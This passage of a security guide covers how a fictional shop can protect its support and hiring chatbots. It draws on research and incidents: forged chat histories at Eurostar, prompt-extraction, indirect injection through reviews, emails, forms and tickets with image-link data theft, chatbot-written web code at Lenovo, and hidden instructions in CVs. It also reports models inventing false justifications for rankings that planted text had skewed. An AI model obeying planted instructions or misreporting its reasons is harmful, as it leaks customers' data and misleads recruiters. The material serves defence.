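PolicyGuide adds about $0.40 to the cost of a conversation. It removes the first forbidden change the agent attempts after each customer message, but if the agent immediately repeated the change, it would go through. Kang and colleagues advise against making PolicyGuide the only control on high-stakes actions.

A newer model isn't always safer. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent five models 100 messages from customers seeking undeserved benefits, spread over ten kinds of service. After adjustment for the kind of service and the grader, the attacks succeeded against GPT-5 22.5% of the time and against the older GPT-4o 8.5% of the time. The success rate was highest against DeepSeek v3.2, at 26.5%, and lowest against Claude Opus 4.1, at 6.5%. Across all the models, about 56% of attacks on airline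 support worked, but only about 2% of those on a second-hand marketplace. The models had no tools and the test scored only their first replies, so it measured how often they went along with the customer rather than how much money was lost. With about ten messages for each kind of service, the ranking may depend heavily on which messages were used.

The hardest test, *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), covers banking. A simulated caller tried 107 frauds on each of four agents, which handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of them safely. These results come from a single run graded by a language model. The grading was strict, and an agent could fail for giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a person, so a failure doesn't always mean stolen money. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell from 64.5% to 51% when it had to find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

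Seventeen of the frauds took several steps. The two better agents handled eight or nine of these, while the other two handled only four. In these cases the last request looks acceptable by itself. For example, a transfer between a caller's own accounts is normal unless the caller has already admitted that the money belongs to someone else. A check of only the final request will miss the fraud.

### Conversations that the browser can rewrite

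Customers can more easily talk a chatbot out of its rules if they can also edit its earlier messages. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found this flaw in the chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator.

The browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with each new message, according to Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026). Software screened new messages for forbidden content and signed those that passed, but the server checked only the signature on the latest message. Donald could therefore rewrite an earlier message in his own browser and add a harmless one at the end, and the server would pass the whole conversation to the model. He got the bot to reveal its system prompt and its model's name.

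The bot also wrote its replies in HTML, the code of web pages, so that it could link to help articles, and the chat window displayed that HTML without removing unsafe code. Donald made the bot return code of his choosing, which ran only in his own browser and harmed nobody else. However, the server accepted any string as a conversation or message identifier without checking that it had issued that identifier. An attacker might therefore have been able to place code in another customer's chat, though Donald did not test this.

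According to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the bot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk because it was all behind a login. In *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, mldangelo, who develops a competing testing tool, similarly points out that Donald showed no access to other people's data and no concrete harm. Donald wrote that the risk would be greater when the bot could reach personal data. Eurostar fixed the flaws after an argument with the researchers.

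The same fault would be more serious at Pellow's because the bot there pays refunds, and Kaya and colleagues found that forged messages often got chatbots to do things they otherwise refused to do.

The simplest fix is to store the conversation on the server. The browser then sends only the new message and a conversation ID, and the server checks that the conversation belongs to the current session. The server should also send the model's replies as plain text and use its own code to add links to help pages from a fixed list.

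A vendor that doesn't want to store conversations can sign each one as a whole, including its number and the order and roles of its messages. If the server only signs messages individually, a customer can delete a refusal or paste in a genuine reply from another chat, and every signature will still be valid. Even with the whole conversation signed, the customer can send back an older version from before the refusal and try again. To prevent that, the server must remember the latest turn of each conversation, and at that point it is usually simpler to store the text.

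### Assuming that customers can read the system prompt

Dror and Lanyado got Rufus's system prompt by asking a few simple questions. Customers can argue with an instruction to keep the prompt secret, as they can with any other rule. Pellow's should therefore write its prompt as if it were going to publish it on its website, and leave out passwords, supplier prices and discount codes.

If the prompt contains a 20% discount code and tells the bot to offer it only to customers who are about to leave, someone will eventually extract the code and post it online. It is safer to give the bot a tool that checks whether the account qualifies and then creates a single-use code tied to that account.

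Keeping a policy secret does have some value. When Nakash and colleagues removed the component of their attack that analysed the airline's policy, its success rate fell from 70% to 55%. But Pellow's can't hide its refund policy from dishonest customers, because all customers need to know it.

### The refund rule in the prompt and in code

Pellow's takes back unwanted items for 30 days after delivery and refers refunds above £50 to staff. In the first version of the bot, these rules are in the system prompt, and the refund tool pays whatever amount the model requests. Tom has a £45 lamp that arrived 90 days ago. He tells the bot that he was in hospital and that the manager promised him more time. If such attempts succeed one time in five, as attacks on GPT-5.4 did, and Tom opens five chats, he has up to a 67% chance of a refund (1 − 0.8⁵). His actual chance is probably lower because in some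 cases every attempt fails. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on 70% of tries. If the tries were independent, 99% of cases would have had a successful attack within four tries, but Nakash and colleagues observed 85%.

In the second version, the model finds out which item Tom wants to return and why, then sends a proposal containing only the item and a reason from a fixed list. The tool's code decides:

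1. The item must be on an order that belongs to the account in Tom's login session.
2. The carrier's record must show delivery no more than 30 days ago.
3. The item must have no earlier refund.
4. The code takes the amount from the order record. If the total refunded on that order would exceed £50, the request goes to staff.
5. The money goes back to the card that paid.

Tom's request fails at step 2, and his story can't change the delivery date. Step 4 uses the total for the order because two £45 refunds on a £90 lamp would each pass a limit on single refunds.

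The model might still wrongly tell Tom that his money is on its way. The server should therefore show its own notice, in fixed wording, whenever the tool has paid a refund. A message in the chat window should explain that only this notice confirms a refund.

PolicyGuide's checker accepts facts only from tool results and uses customers' messages only to establish their choices and consent. Pellow's can use the same division to convert its other rules to code. For each sentence of its written policy, it would list the facts that decide the outcome and the record that holds each one. The code would read those records, and the model would pass it only the customer's request.

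Genuine exceptions need a record too. If the manager did promise Tom more time, she enters a later deadline on his order, and the code uses it. He then gets his refund without having to persuade the bot.

No record shows whether a lamp arrived cracked. The code can require a photo or the return of the lamp, and send staff any second damage claim from the same account within a year. It should save every request the model proposes, including the refused ones. If a customer first says that she dropped the lamp, learns that the shop doesn't refund accidents, and then reports that it arrived broken, the second request looks valid until someone sees the first. The first request reveals the change only if the model reported her original reason correctly, so staff should be able to read the conversation as well.

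Code can also enforce a rule wrongly. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a system of code checks for agents' tools, on ordinary airline tasks. The share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but the share of permitted changes it completed fell from 43% to 21%. PolicyGuide raised both figures, to 97.9% and 59%, which suggests that improving safety does not have to make service worse.

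Pellow's should therefore test its refund code with honest requests as well as dishonest ones. A request for a lamp that arrived 30 days ago should pass, and one for a lamp that arrived 31 days ago should fail unless staff have extended the deadline. If the delivery date is missing, the request should go to staff, because automatic refusal would deny refunds to honest customers and automatic approval would give one to anyone whose tracking record was lost.

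## Handling messages, tickets and web pages that carry hidden instructions

A customer who tries to talk a support bot into a late refund has to open the chat and ask, and a date check in the refund code will stop him. In an indirect injection, the attacker instead leaves text where the bot will read it later, while serving someone else. Customer service bots read a lot of text that outsiders can write, including contact forms, emails, support tickets, help-forum posts, order notes and product reviews. Of the 100 shops that Kaya and colleagues sampled, 13 had chatbots that used product reviews to answer questions.

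### The three ingredients of a data theft

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that it is dangerous for a model to be able to do three things at once: read private data, read text that an outsider can write, and send information out.

At Pellow's, Tom might steal a customer's home address by posting a review that tells the bot to add a picture to its reply, with the home address written into the picture's web address. Ruth has just had the bot look up her order, and now she asks about the lamp he reviewed. The search of the document store returns Tom's review, the model follows it, and Ruth's browser sends her home address to Tom's server when it requests the picture.

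The attack needs every ingredient. If the document store holds no reviews, the bot never reads the instruction. If the bot can't look up orders, its reply contains nothing worth stealing. If the chat window doesn't load pictures from outside, Ruth's address stays on her screen. Removing any one ingredient stops the attack however Tom words the review, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious text works only most of the time. Willison points out that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If each email has an independent 5% chance of passing such a filter, an attacker who sends 100 has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through.

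This argument applies only to data theft. A bot with no way to send anything out can still follow a planted instruction to recommend a competitor's lamp or cancel an order.

A customer service bot can seldom do without private data or text from outsiders, since its job is to read customers' messages and look up their orders. Willison thinks the easiest part of the attack to remove is the channel that sends data to the attacker, and most of the vendors whose flaws he has collected fixed them that way. But this is harder when the attacker is the person the bot is supposed to answer.

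### A service agent that answered strangers' emails

Microsoft had published a customer service agent by the consultancy McKinsey as an example use of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents. The agent read incoming emails, looked up the customer and forwarded the request to the right employee. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a simplified replica and attacked it by email.

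Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of McKinsey's agent. The researchers first emailed the agent and got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. Another email made it send back a whole file listing the staff responsible for each customer account, and another made it send as many Salesforce customer records as fitted into one message. No employee had to click on anything. The records were not real, because the replica used a Salesforce test environment, according to Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. The demonstration shows that the design was unsafe, but not that McKinsey's own agent ever leaked anything. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the demonstration as sobering, although its writer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports.

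An attacker could reach the agent through a mailbox that accepted mail from anyone. The agent's lookup tool had more access than it needed, since it could read every customer's record although each email concerned one customer. The agent could also email whoever had written to it, so it could send those records to the attacker.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft fixed it by 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty, but did not describe the fix. Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise and block injected instructions. Zenity has a product to sell, but its expectation that other wordings will get through is reasonable because a classifier leaves all three ingredients in place.

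Zenity advises operators to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. That suits an agent for employees, but a shop's support mailbox has to accept mail from strangers. Allowing the agent to reply only to the sender wouldn't help, since here the sender was the thief. The operator therefore needs to remove the agent's access to other people's data. If an email that has passed the sender checks gives the agent access only to the records of the account at that address, even a malicious email can retrieve only the sender's own orders.

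The researchers presented the work at security conferences in August 2025. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of their talk, says they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that all of them remain open to similar attacks. The summary supports the count but not the warning, and some of the agents probably had no private data or no way to send it out.

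### Public forms that feed the sales records

Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website that turns each visitor's enquiry into a sales record, called a lead. Employees can then ask about leads through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Noma Security found that an outsider could write instructions into the form and have the agent follow them. It named the flaw ForcedLeak, rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, and reported it on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025).

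The stranger's text came in through the form and had no effect until an employee asked the agent about the new lead. The agent had excess permission because it could read other customers' records while handling that text. The data could then leave through an image, as in Tom's review. Salesforce allowed content only from a list of trusted domains (website names), but one of them had expired, so an attacker could have registered it.

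Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce took back the expired domain and enforced its list of trusted addresses. The company told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that agents could no longer send output to untrusted web addresses.

That repair blocked one route for leaking data but did not change the form. In April 2026 researchers used a public lead form to make Agentforce send lead data out by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it now requires a person to confirm an agent's emails by default (Claw Times, 2026). This step protects the data only if the employee sees the full recipient address and text and reads them.

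CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) credits the security company Capsule with this finding and a similar one in Copilot Studio. The Copilot Studio attack used a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The agent could read customer data unrelated to the form and email it to an address the attacker chose. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. Claw Times, summarising other press reports, writes that the patch did not fully keep data from leaving, while Security Boulevard describes the flaw as patched. Operators with such a form can avoid relying on the patch alone by limiting the agent's outgoing mail to the company's own addresses.

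### Tickets that employees' assistants read

The risk is greater when an employee's AI assistant reads the hidden instructions, because it has the employee's access rights and reads tickets from everybody. Researchers demonstrated three such attacks in 2025. Two targeted the assistant in Cursor, an AI code editor, and the third targeted Salesforce's Einstein.

| Assistant and connected system | Entry point | Excess permission | Way out | Repair |
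|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Supabase, a database service | A customer's support ticket | A database role that ignores the rules on which rows each user may read | The assistant wrote private data into the ticket, where the customer could read it | A read-only mode, a choice of which tools to switch on, and advice to connect only test data |
| Cursor with Jira, which tracks tickets and tasks | An email to a support mailbox that opens tickets automatically | Access to secret keys on the developer's computer | The assistant sent the keys to the attacker | None to the product; Cursor advised users to connect only sources they trust |
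| Einstein with Salesforce | A public form that opens a support case | The right to edit every contact record | The company's later emails to customers would pass through the attacker's mail server | Salesforce said that it was working on a fix and gave no date |

The Supabase attack involved no email, picture or link. Willison (2025) notes that a single connector supplied all three ingredients. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports no known leak at any customer. Supabase's engineers had already wrapped query results in warnings to the model and tried classifiers, which reduced the risk without eliminating it. Supabase now recommends read-only mode by default. This stops the assistant from writing data back into a ticket, but it can still read more data than it should, and that data could leave through any other connected tool that sends messages.

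The Einstein attack affected only companies that had switched on a particular ready-made action. At Pellow's, any change of contact email must be approved from the old address, which would block the attack.

### Real misuse in 2026

A search for real misuse in 2026, as opposed to demonstrations, found one clear case. The victim was Cline, a software company that makes an AI coding tool. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues (bug reports) on its public GitHub page, where anyone can file one.

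On 17 February 2026 an unknown person released an altered version of Cline's software. It installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of developers who updated within about eight hours, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The attacker got in through the text of a GitHub issue. The job that sorted issues should have had no path to the credentials for publishing software, but the attacker reached them through a file store shared by automated jobs on GitHub, according to the AI Incident Database. The attacker then used a stolen publishing token to release the altered version. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline reports that it revoked the token and published a corrected version the same day. It also reports finding no evidence that users' data had leaked and describes OpenClaw as harmless.

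The security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January, 47 days before the release. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the attack to Khan's own test code, which the attacker found before Khan published his findings on 9 February. The token still worked on 17 February, the day of the release.

Scans of the public web have found few attempts at data theft. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 injections aimed at extracting secrets. Customer support agents were the main targets, but nine of the 13 injections asked only for the system prompt. Google also found few attempts at data theft, none of them sophisticated, but its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither scan covered tickets, emails or form entries. A successful theft may also look like an ordinary email from the support agent, so there may be more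 cases than the one known.

### Web code in the chatbot's replies

A chatbot's own output can also carry an attack. Lena, a customer service chatbot on Lenovo's website, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how one 400-character message made Lena write its answer as web code. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history with the code intact. If the customer then asked for a human, the support worker's browser opened the history and ran the code.

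The code sent the browser's session cookie to a server the researchers controlled. With a support worker's cookie, an attacker could get into the support system and perhaps read other customers' chats. Cybernews says an attacker might also run commands on the company's computers, but its researchers didn't try this, and browsers normally prevent web pages from doing it. The researchers reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, and Lenovo had dealt with it by 18 August, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo said that no customers had been at risk.

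The customer in this case typed the instruction directly, as Donald did at Eurostar, but it harmed the next person to open the conversation.

The main fix is escaping, which replaces characters that a browser treats as the start of code, such as the angle brackets around a web page's formatting commands, with harmless equivalents that look the same on the screen. With escaping, the support worker would have seen some odd text and no code would have run. Software should escape text at the moment it displays it, on every screen, because escaping replies in the customer's chat window but not on the staff dashboard would leave the same flaw Lenovo had.

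Cybernews also recommends limiting which characters customers can type. This is weaker, because a model can write web code that appears nowhere in the customer's message, and the limit could block an honest customer's request for "lamps < £50". Two other measures limit the harm if someone forgets to escape a field. The site can mark its session cookie as unreadable to code on the page, which would have stopped the theft of the cookie, though injected code could still act within the worker's open session. It can also send the browser a content security policy, which lists where a page may load code and pictures from and where it may send data.

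### Closing the ways out

Anything that lets text reach another computer is a possible way out, and the ForcedLeak repair shows what happens when a vendor closes them one at a time. Pellow's should go through its tools and chat window and set a rule for each:

- **Email.** Messages go only to the address on the customer's account, never to one that the model supplies.
- **Pictures.** The chat window shows only product photos that the shop's code inserts. A picture is more dangerous than a link because the browser fetches it without a click.
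- **Links.** Only the server's code writes links. A link that the model composes can carry private data in its address, and a customer who clicks it sends the data on.
- **Web search.** A bot that can look up customers shouldn't search the web, because the search terms themselves leave the company.
- **Records that other people can read.** The bot can't write to reviews, forum threads or another customer's ticket.

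A list of allowed addresses protects data only if every site on it is safe. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, that could steal emails and files after a single click. Microsoft's list allowed pictures from its own search engine, Bing. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that one of Bing's functions fetches a picture from any address it receives, so Bing would have passed the stolen text to the attacker's server. Pellow's should therefore allow only the server that holds its product photos, check every year that it still owns each domain on the list, and exclude any site that fetches or forwards addresses supplied by others.

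The same attack exploited a timing flaw that let the browser act on the reply before the software had finished cleaning it. Many chat windows display a reply word by word as the model writes it, so a check on the completed reply comes too late to stop the browser from requesting a picture. The chat window should treat every fragment as plain text from the start.

### The review page at Pellow's

The vendor set up the support bot by copying the shop's whole website, including reviews, into the document store. To fix this, Pellow's first lists every source of text the bot or its staff will read, and who can write to each.

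| Source | Who can write to it | What Pellow's does |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions and returns policy | Pellow's staff | Load them into the store |
| Reviews | Any customer | Leave them out of the store |
| Help-forum posts | Anyone who registers | Leave them out; staff rewrite useful answers as help pages |
| Contact form and support emails | Anyone | Let the bot read them with access only to the verified sender's records, or to none |
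| Delivery notes on orders | The customer | Leave them out of what the order tool returns |
| Courier updates | The courier | Turn them into one of a few fixed statuses, such as "delivered" |
| Saved chats | The customer and the model | Show them to staff as escaped text |

Pellow's owns the site, so it doesn't need software to work out which parts of a page customers wrote. Its descriptions and reviews are in separate tables of the shop's database, so the vendor can load the descriptions directly instead of copying web pages. This also removes text that people can't see. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and an employee checking the lamp's page would have missed text hidden that way.

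The vendor then has to delete the old store and build a new one, because switching off the copying leaves earlier reviews in place. To check the result, a tester posts a review that calls the lamp by an invented nickname and asks the bot about it after the next update. The nickname should not appear in the answer or in the record of passages the search returned.

When Ruth asks what other buyers thought of the lamp, the model can request its reviews. The server escapes them and displays them in her chat window without passing them to the model. The shop's code can also give the model the average rating and the number of reviews, because two numbers can't carry an instruction. The bot can't summarise complaints under this design, so Ruth has to read a few reviews herself.

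Suppose Tom posts his review again. The search can't return it because the store doesn't contain it. If a new version of the vendor's software starts copying pages into the store again by mistake, the model may follow the review's instructions and write an image link containing Ruth's address. Her chat window would show the link as plain text and her browser wouldn't request the image, so Tom would get the address only if there were a second mistake.

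The contact form needs a different arrangement, because the bot's job is to read it. Tom isn't logged in, so the bot that reads his message has no account tools and the message can do little harm there. When an employee later uses an assistant to summarise the morning's tickets, one run may read Tom's ticket alongside Ruth's, which brings back the danger of the Supabase case. Pellow's should have the assistant summarise each ticket in a separate run that holds only that customer's records, and the server should file each summary under the ticket it came from. A hostile ticket can then spoil only its own summary.

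## Handling job applications that carry hidden instructions

Like an assistant that summarises support tickets, the hiring bot at Pellow's reads documents that strangers wrote. But an applicant writes the document the bot is judging, and a better score may lead to a job. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, adds that a recruiter may open the file. Any planted text therefore has to reach the text-extraction software while staying invisible on the page, for instance as white letters on a white background or in a tiny font.

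Many applicants also think the screening is unfair. In April 2026 Enhancv, a company that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,066 job seekers in the United States. Half had been rejected at least once in the past year without hearing from a human, and most of that half blamed a machine. Fortune (2025), reporting on a survey by the hiring software company Greenhouse, notes that job seekers may see their own use of AI as "leveling the playing field". Employers should therefore expect hidden text even from people who would not lie to get a refund.

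### What applicants hide

The most common trick, keyword stuffing, is older than language models. The applicant hides a list of skills or a copy of the job advertisement so that screening software finds more matches. The hidden text is doubtful evidence of the applicant's skills, but it contains no instruction, so it isn't strictly prompt injection, although some researchers count it as such.

Other applicants hide an instruction to rate them highly, which is prompt injection in the full sense. People Matters relays the case of Paul Lee, chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, who found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. The text told AI systems to ignore their earlier instructions.

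A CV could also be used to attack the employer by making the model reveal other applicants' details or send an email, but only if the model can do those things. The hidden instructions quoted in the largest study of real CVs are all meant to get the applicant a better result.

### How many CVs contain hidden text

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, for hidden instructions and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, has given the press figures from its own systems (HRreview), and Greenhouse has given its figures to The Independent.

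| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse survey, 2025 | US job seekers who say they have used hidden text against AI filters | 41% | Self-report |
| Greenhouse survey, 2025 | US hiring managers who have caught applicants using AI deceptively in any way, including scripts and deepfakes | 65% | Self-report |
| ManpowerGroup | Scanned CVs that contain hidden text | About 10% | Company statement |
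| Greenhouse's platform | Applications with "resume hacks", including AI prompts | 1% | Company statement |
| Zhang and colleagues | CVs with hidden text that seems meant to influence software | About 1% | Count from files |

The 41% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of files, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. If 41% of applicants hid text in every CV they sent, the share of files with hidden text would be about 40 times higher. Some respondents probably tried it once, and others may have understood the question loosely. ManpowerGroup's 10% may include any text that doesn't show on the page, even if the applicant didn't hide it on purpose.

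The true share could be above or below the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a lower bound. When they checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the flags were correct, so roughly 280 of the 2,030 were probably false alarms and the correctly flagged share is nearer 0.9%. They also read 100 CVs that had passed two detectors and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, up to 3% of the CVs that passed could still contain hidden text, so the true share could be as high as 4%.

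In the older of the study's two collections, the share of CVs with hidden instructions was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Yet *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article, describes a sevenfold rise in the number of such CVs between July 2024 and November 2025. In the collection that covers those months, their share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, so the rise came from growth in the total number of CVs.

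Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained only keywords or claims. Hidden instructions appeared in about one CV in 900 in the newer collection and one in 2,500 in the older one. At either rate, an employer with 200 applicants would usually receive no CVs with hidden instructions.

### What hidden text does to a score

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text helped anyone. HRreview mentions a graduate who had no reply to 60 applications and got several interviews after adding hidden prompts, but she may have changed other things too. Controlled experiments show that such prompts can work, though this depends heavily on the model. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* doubts that they do.

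Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, 100 times for each setting. They added to one CV either a sentence of praise or an order to rank the applicant above all others. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years' experience, and in the other, five had ten years and five had five. The table shows the average number of places gained.

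| Who added the text | Model | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal applicants | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equal applicants | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A weaker applicant in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| A weaker applicant in the mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

If the five stronger applicants normally take the top five places, the weaker ones average eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places puts a weaker applicant near the top. The advantage shrank as more applicants used hidden instructions. Among equally strong applicants ranked by DeepSeek, it was close to zero once about eight in ten used them. Baxi and colleagues tested no defences.

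Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested attacks on 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Models sorted each applicant into no match, potential match or strong match, and an attack succeeded if the label improved. Hidden instructions succeeded 8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-5 mini, they succeeded 92% of the time with minimal reasoning and 21% with high reasoning. Hidden keywords succeeded between 7% and 23% of the time on ten of the 12 model settings, and more than 80% on the other two. The most effective text, which claimed that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements, succeeded at least 33% of the time on every setting and 97.5% on GPT-4o mini.

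The two defences also made the model reject more honest applicants. One was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, and the other was extra training to recognise planted instructions. Together they cut attack success by 26.3 percentage points, but the share of honest applicants the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 26.8%, a relative drop of about 42%. The sentence alone lowered that share to 33.7% and did almost nothing against the attack that claimed the requirements had been relaxed.

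More recent models also follow instructions planted in CVs. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Compliance with the planted instructions fell from about 96% to below 6% when the prompt clearly marked the CV as material to judge, but the marking was not reliable on every model. Warning the model and replacing the spaces in the CV with a special character greatly reduced compliance in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the instructions.

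Recruiters can't count on the model's stated reasons to reveal the manipulation. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which a request from a CV or an unauthorised employee reversed a decision, and found a new fault in the model's justification every time. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) asked two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to choose a data scientist from three invented applicants. Hidden text made both recommend the weakest, whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier. The standard version credited him with Python skills that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could check. The reasoning version made no false claim about his skills and argued that, as a native German speaker, he would fit best into the Mannheim office. This small case study had no repeated runs, so it shows that such arguments can occur but not how often.

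### Comparing the extracted text with the page

A detector can extract all the text from a file, render the page as an image, and look for words that don't appear in the image. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors on this idea. The cheaper one measures each piece of text's size, its colour contrast with the background, and how much ink it would leave on the page. It then uses a language model to judge whether any suspicious passage looks like an attempt at manipulation. The other gives the page images and the full extracted text to a model that can process both.

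The cheaper detector took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per CV, and 86.1% of its flags were correct. The more expensive one took nearly 25 seconds and cost $0.0134 per CV, and 92.7% of its flags were correct. Flags were much more reliable when the two agreed. The researchers checked 100 CVs that both had flagged and found hidden text meant to influence software in all of them. They found such text in only 60 of 100 CVs flagged by the cheaper detector alone, and in 41 of 85 flagged by the more expensive one alone. An employer can run the cheaper detector on every CV and the more expensive one on those it flags.

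General-purpose injection detectors did badly on the same CVs. In a test set of 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained injections, PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged nearly all the other CVs. An injected list of skills reads like ordinary CV text, so its wording doesn't reveal the injection.

False alarms have several innocent causes:

- **Template leftovers.** Some CV templates come with hidden text, and an applicant may not know it is there. Decorative text in the background colour and unusual headers also set off the cheaper detector.
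- **Conversion.** Software that turns one file format into another can leave fragments of a watermark.
- **Accessibility text.** A photo or logo can carry a written description for blind readers' software, which doesn't show on the page.
- **Scans.** Scanning software often adds an invisible copy of the words so that people can search the document. These words match the image, so a detector that compares the wording will pass them, but one that flags all invisible text will not.
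- **Detector errors.** The model that reads images sometimes reports that plainly visible text is missing, especially in long CVs.

Barach warns that false alarms are unlikely to affect all applicants equally, because whether an application has unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates the applicant can get. He found that all the planted text his detector missed was visible on the page, where a recruiter could read it. His test used invented documents and no PDFs, so it is stronger evidence for the principle than for the detection rate.

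### Reading each CV separately

Detection becomes less important if the hidden text never reaches the model that scores the CV. Software can convert the CV to an image and read the words from that, as it would with a scanned letter. White text then disappears, whether it holds keywords or commands. This method introduces some spelling mistakes and won't stop an applicant who writes an instruction in plain view.

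Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for a CV-screening assistant. In the simplest, one model reads all the CVs together, so a line planted in one CV can discredit other applicants as well as promote its author. A safer design ranks CVs by how closely their text resembles the job requirements, without a model reading them. But if a model then summarises the best matches, it can follow instructions hidden in them. An applicant can use the public advertisement to write a CV that ranks high enough to be summarised.

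Their more flexible design makes a separate model call for each CV, and each call returns only a score or fixed fields such as years of experience. Ordinary code then compares the results. For written summaries, a model that never sees a CV writes a sentence with blanks, and the models that read the CVs supply the values.

A CV can still raise its own rank or cause the model reading it to report more experience than the applicant has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the ranking risk because a particularly good-looking CV could have the same effect. The comparison is fair to other applicants, whose scores don't change, but a recruiter can't question a hidden false claim as they could one on the page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest showing where each value came from, which helps recruiters find such claims.

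At Pellow's, the model reading a warehouse application returns the applicant's months of warehouse experience, whether they have a forklift licence, and their available shifts from a fixed list. It must also copy the passage that supports each answer. The shop's code checks that the passage appears in the text read from the page image and that the number of months is plausible, then calculates the ranking. Reading each application separately also avoids an order bias unrelated to attacks. When Roy and colleagues asked four models to choose between two CVs, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second.

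The model has no access to other applications, the calendar or email, so it has no other applicants' details to reveal if a CV contains instructions to do so. After a manager chooses whom to see, the shop's code sends invitations to the addresses on the application forms. The server must still check who may open each record, since the McHire exposure came through a staff login and involved no CV.

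### What to do with a flagged applicant

Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, rejects applications that contain hidden text, which she sees almost every week. HRreview reports that she wants candidates who present themselves honestly. Rejection is quick and may deter others, and hiding a false qualification is a good reason not to hire someone. But if about one flag in seven is wrong, as with the cheaper detector, automatic rejection will turn away some applicants because of their résumé template, and those who get no explanation can't correct the mistake.

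An employer that scores only the visible page treats all applicants alike and avoids accusing anyone. Hidden text then doesn't help an applicant, but it carries no penalty, so the applicant has little reason not to try again.

The employer can instead ask the applicant about the hidden text. This lets an innocent person explain, though a dishonest one can also blame the template. Asking takes staff time and may make the applicant feel accused, so it makes sense only when the answer could change the decision. The question should depend on the content of the hidden text. Someone who copied the job advertisement in white text has exaggerated their fit for the job, while a hidden degree that is missing from the visible application may be a lie about a qualification.

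Pellow's would do best to score every applicant on the visible page only, and have a manager read the hidden text of flagged applicants who reach the shortlist. The detector should never lower a score by itself. Barach likewise advises sending flags to a person, with the evidence attached.

### A ranking of 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for warehouse jobs at Pellow's, and the shop will interview 20. Five have hidden text in their CVs, more than the two expected at a 1% rate. Pellow's uses a simple detector that checks text size, text colour and picture descriptions, with no second check. It finds four of the five and also flags three innocent people. At the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured, their cheaper detector would flag an innocent person in only about one in three rankings of this size.

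| Applicant | What the page doesn't show | Flagged | Rank if the model reads everything | Rank from the visible page |
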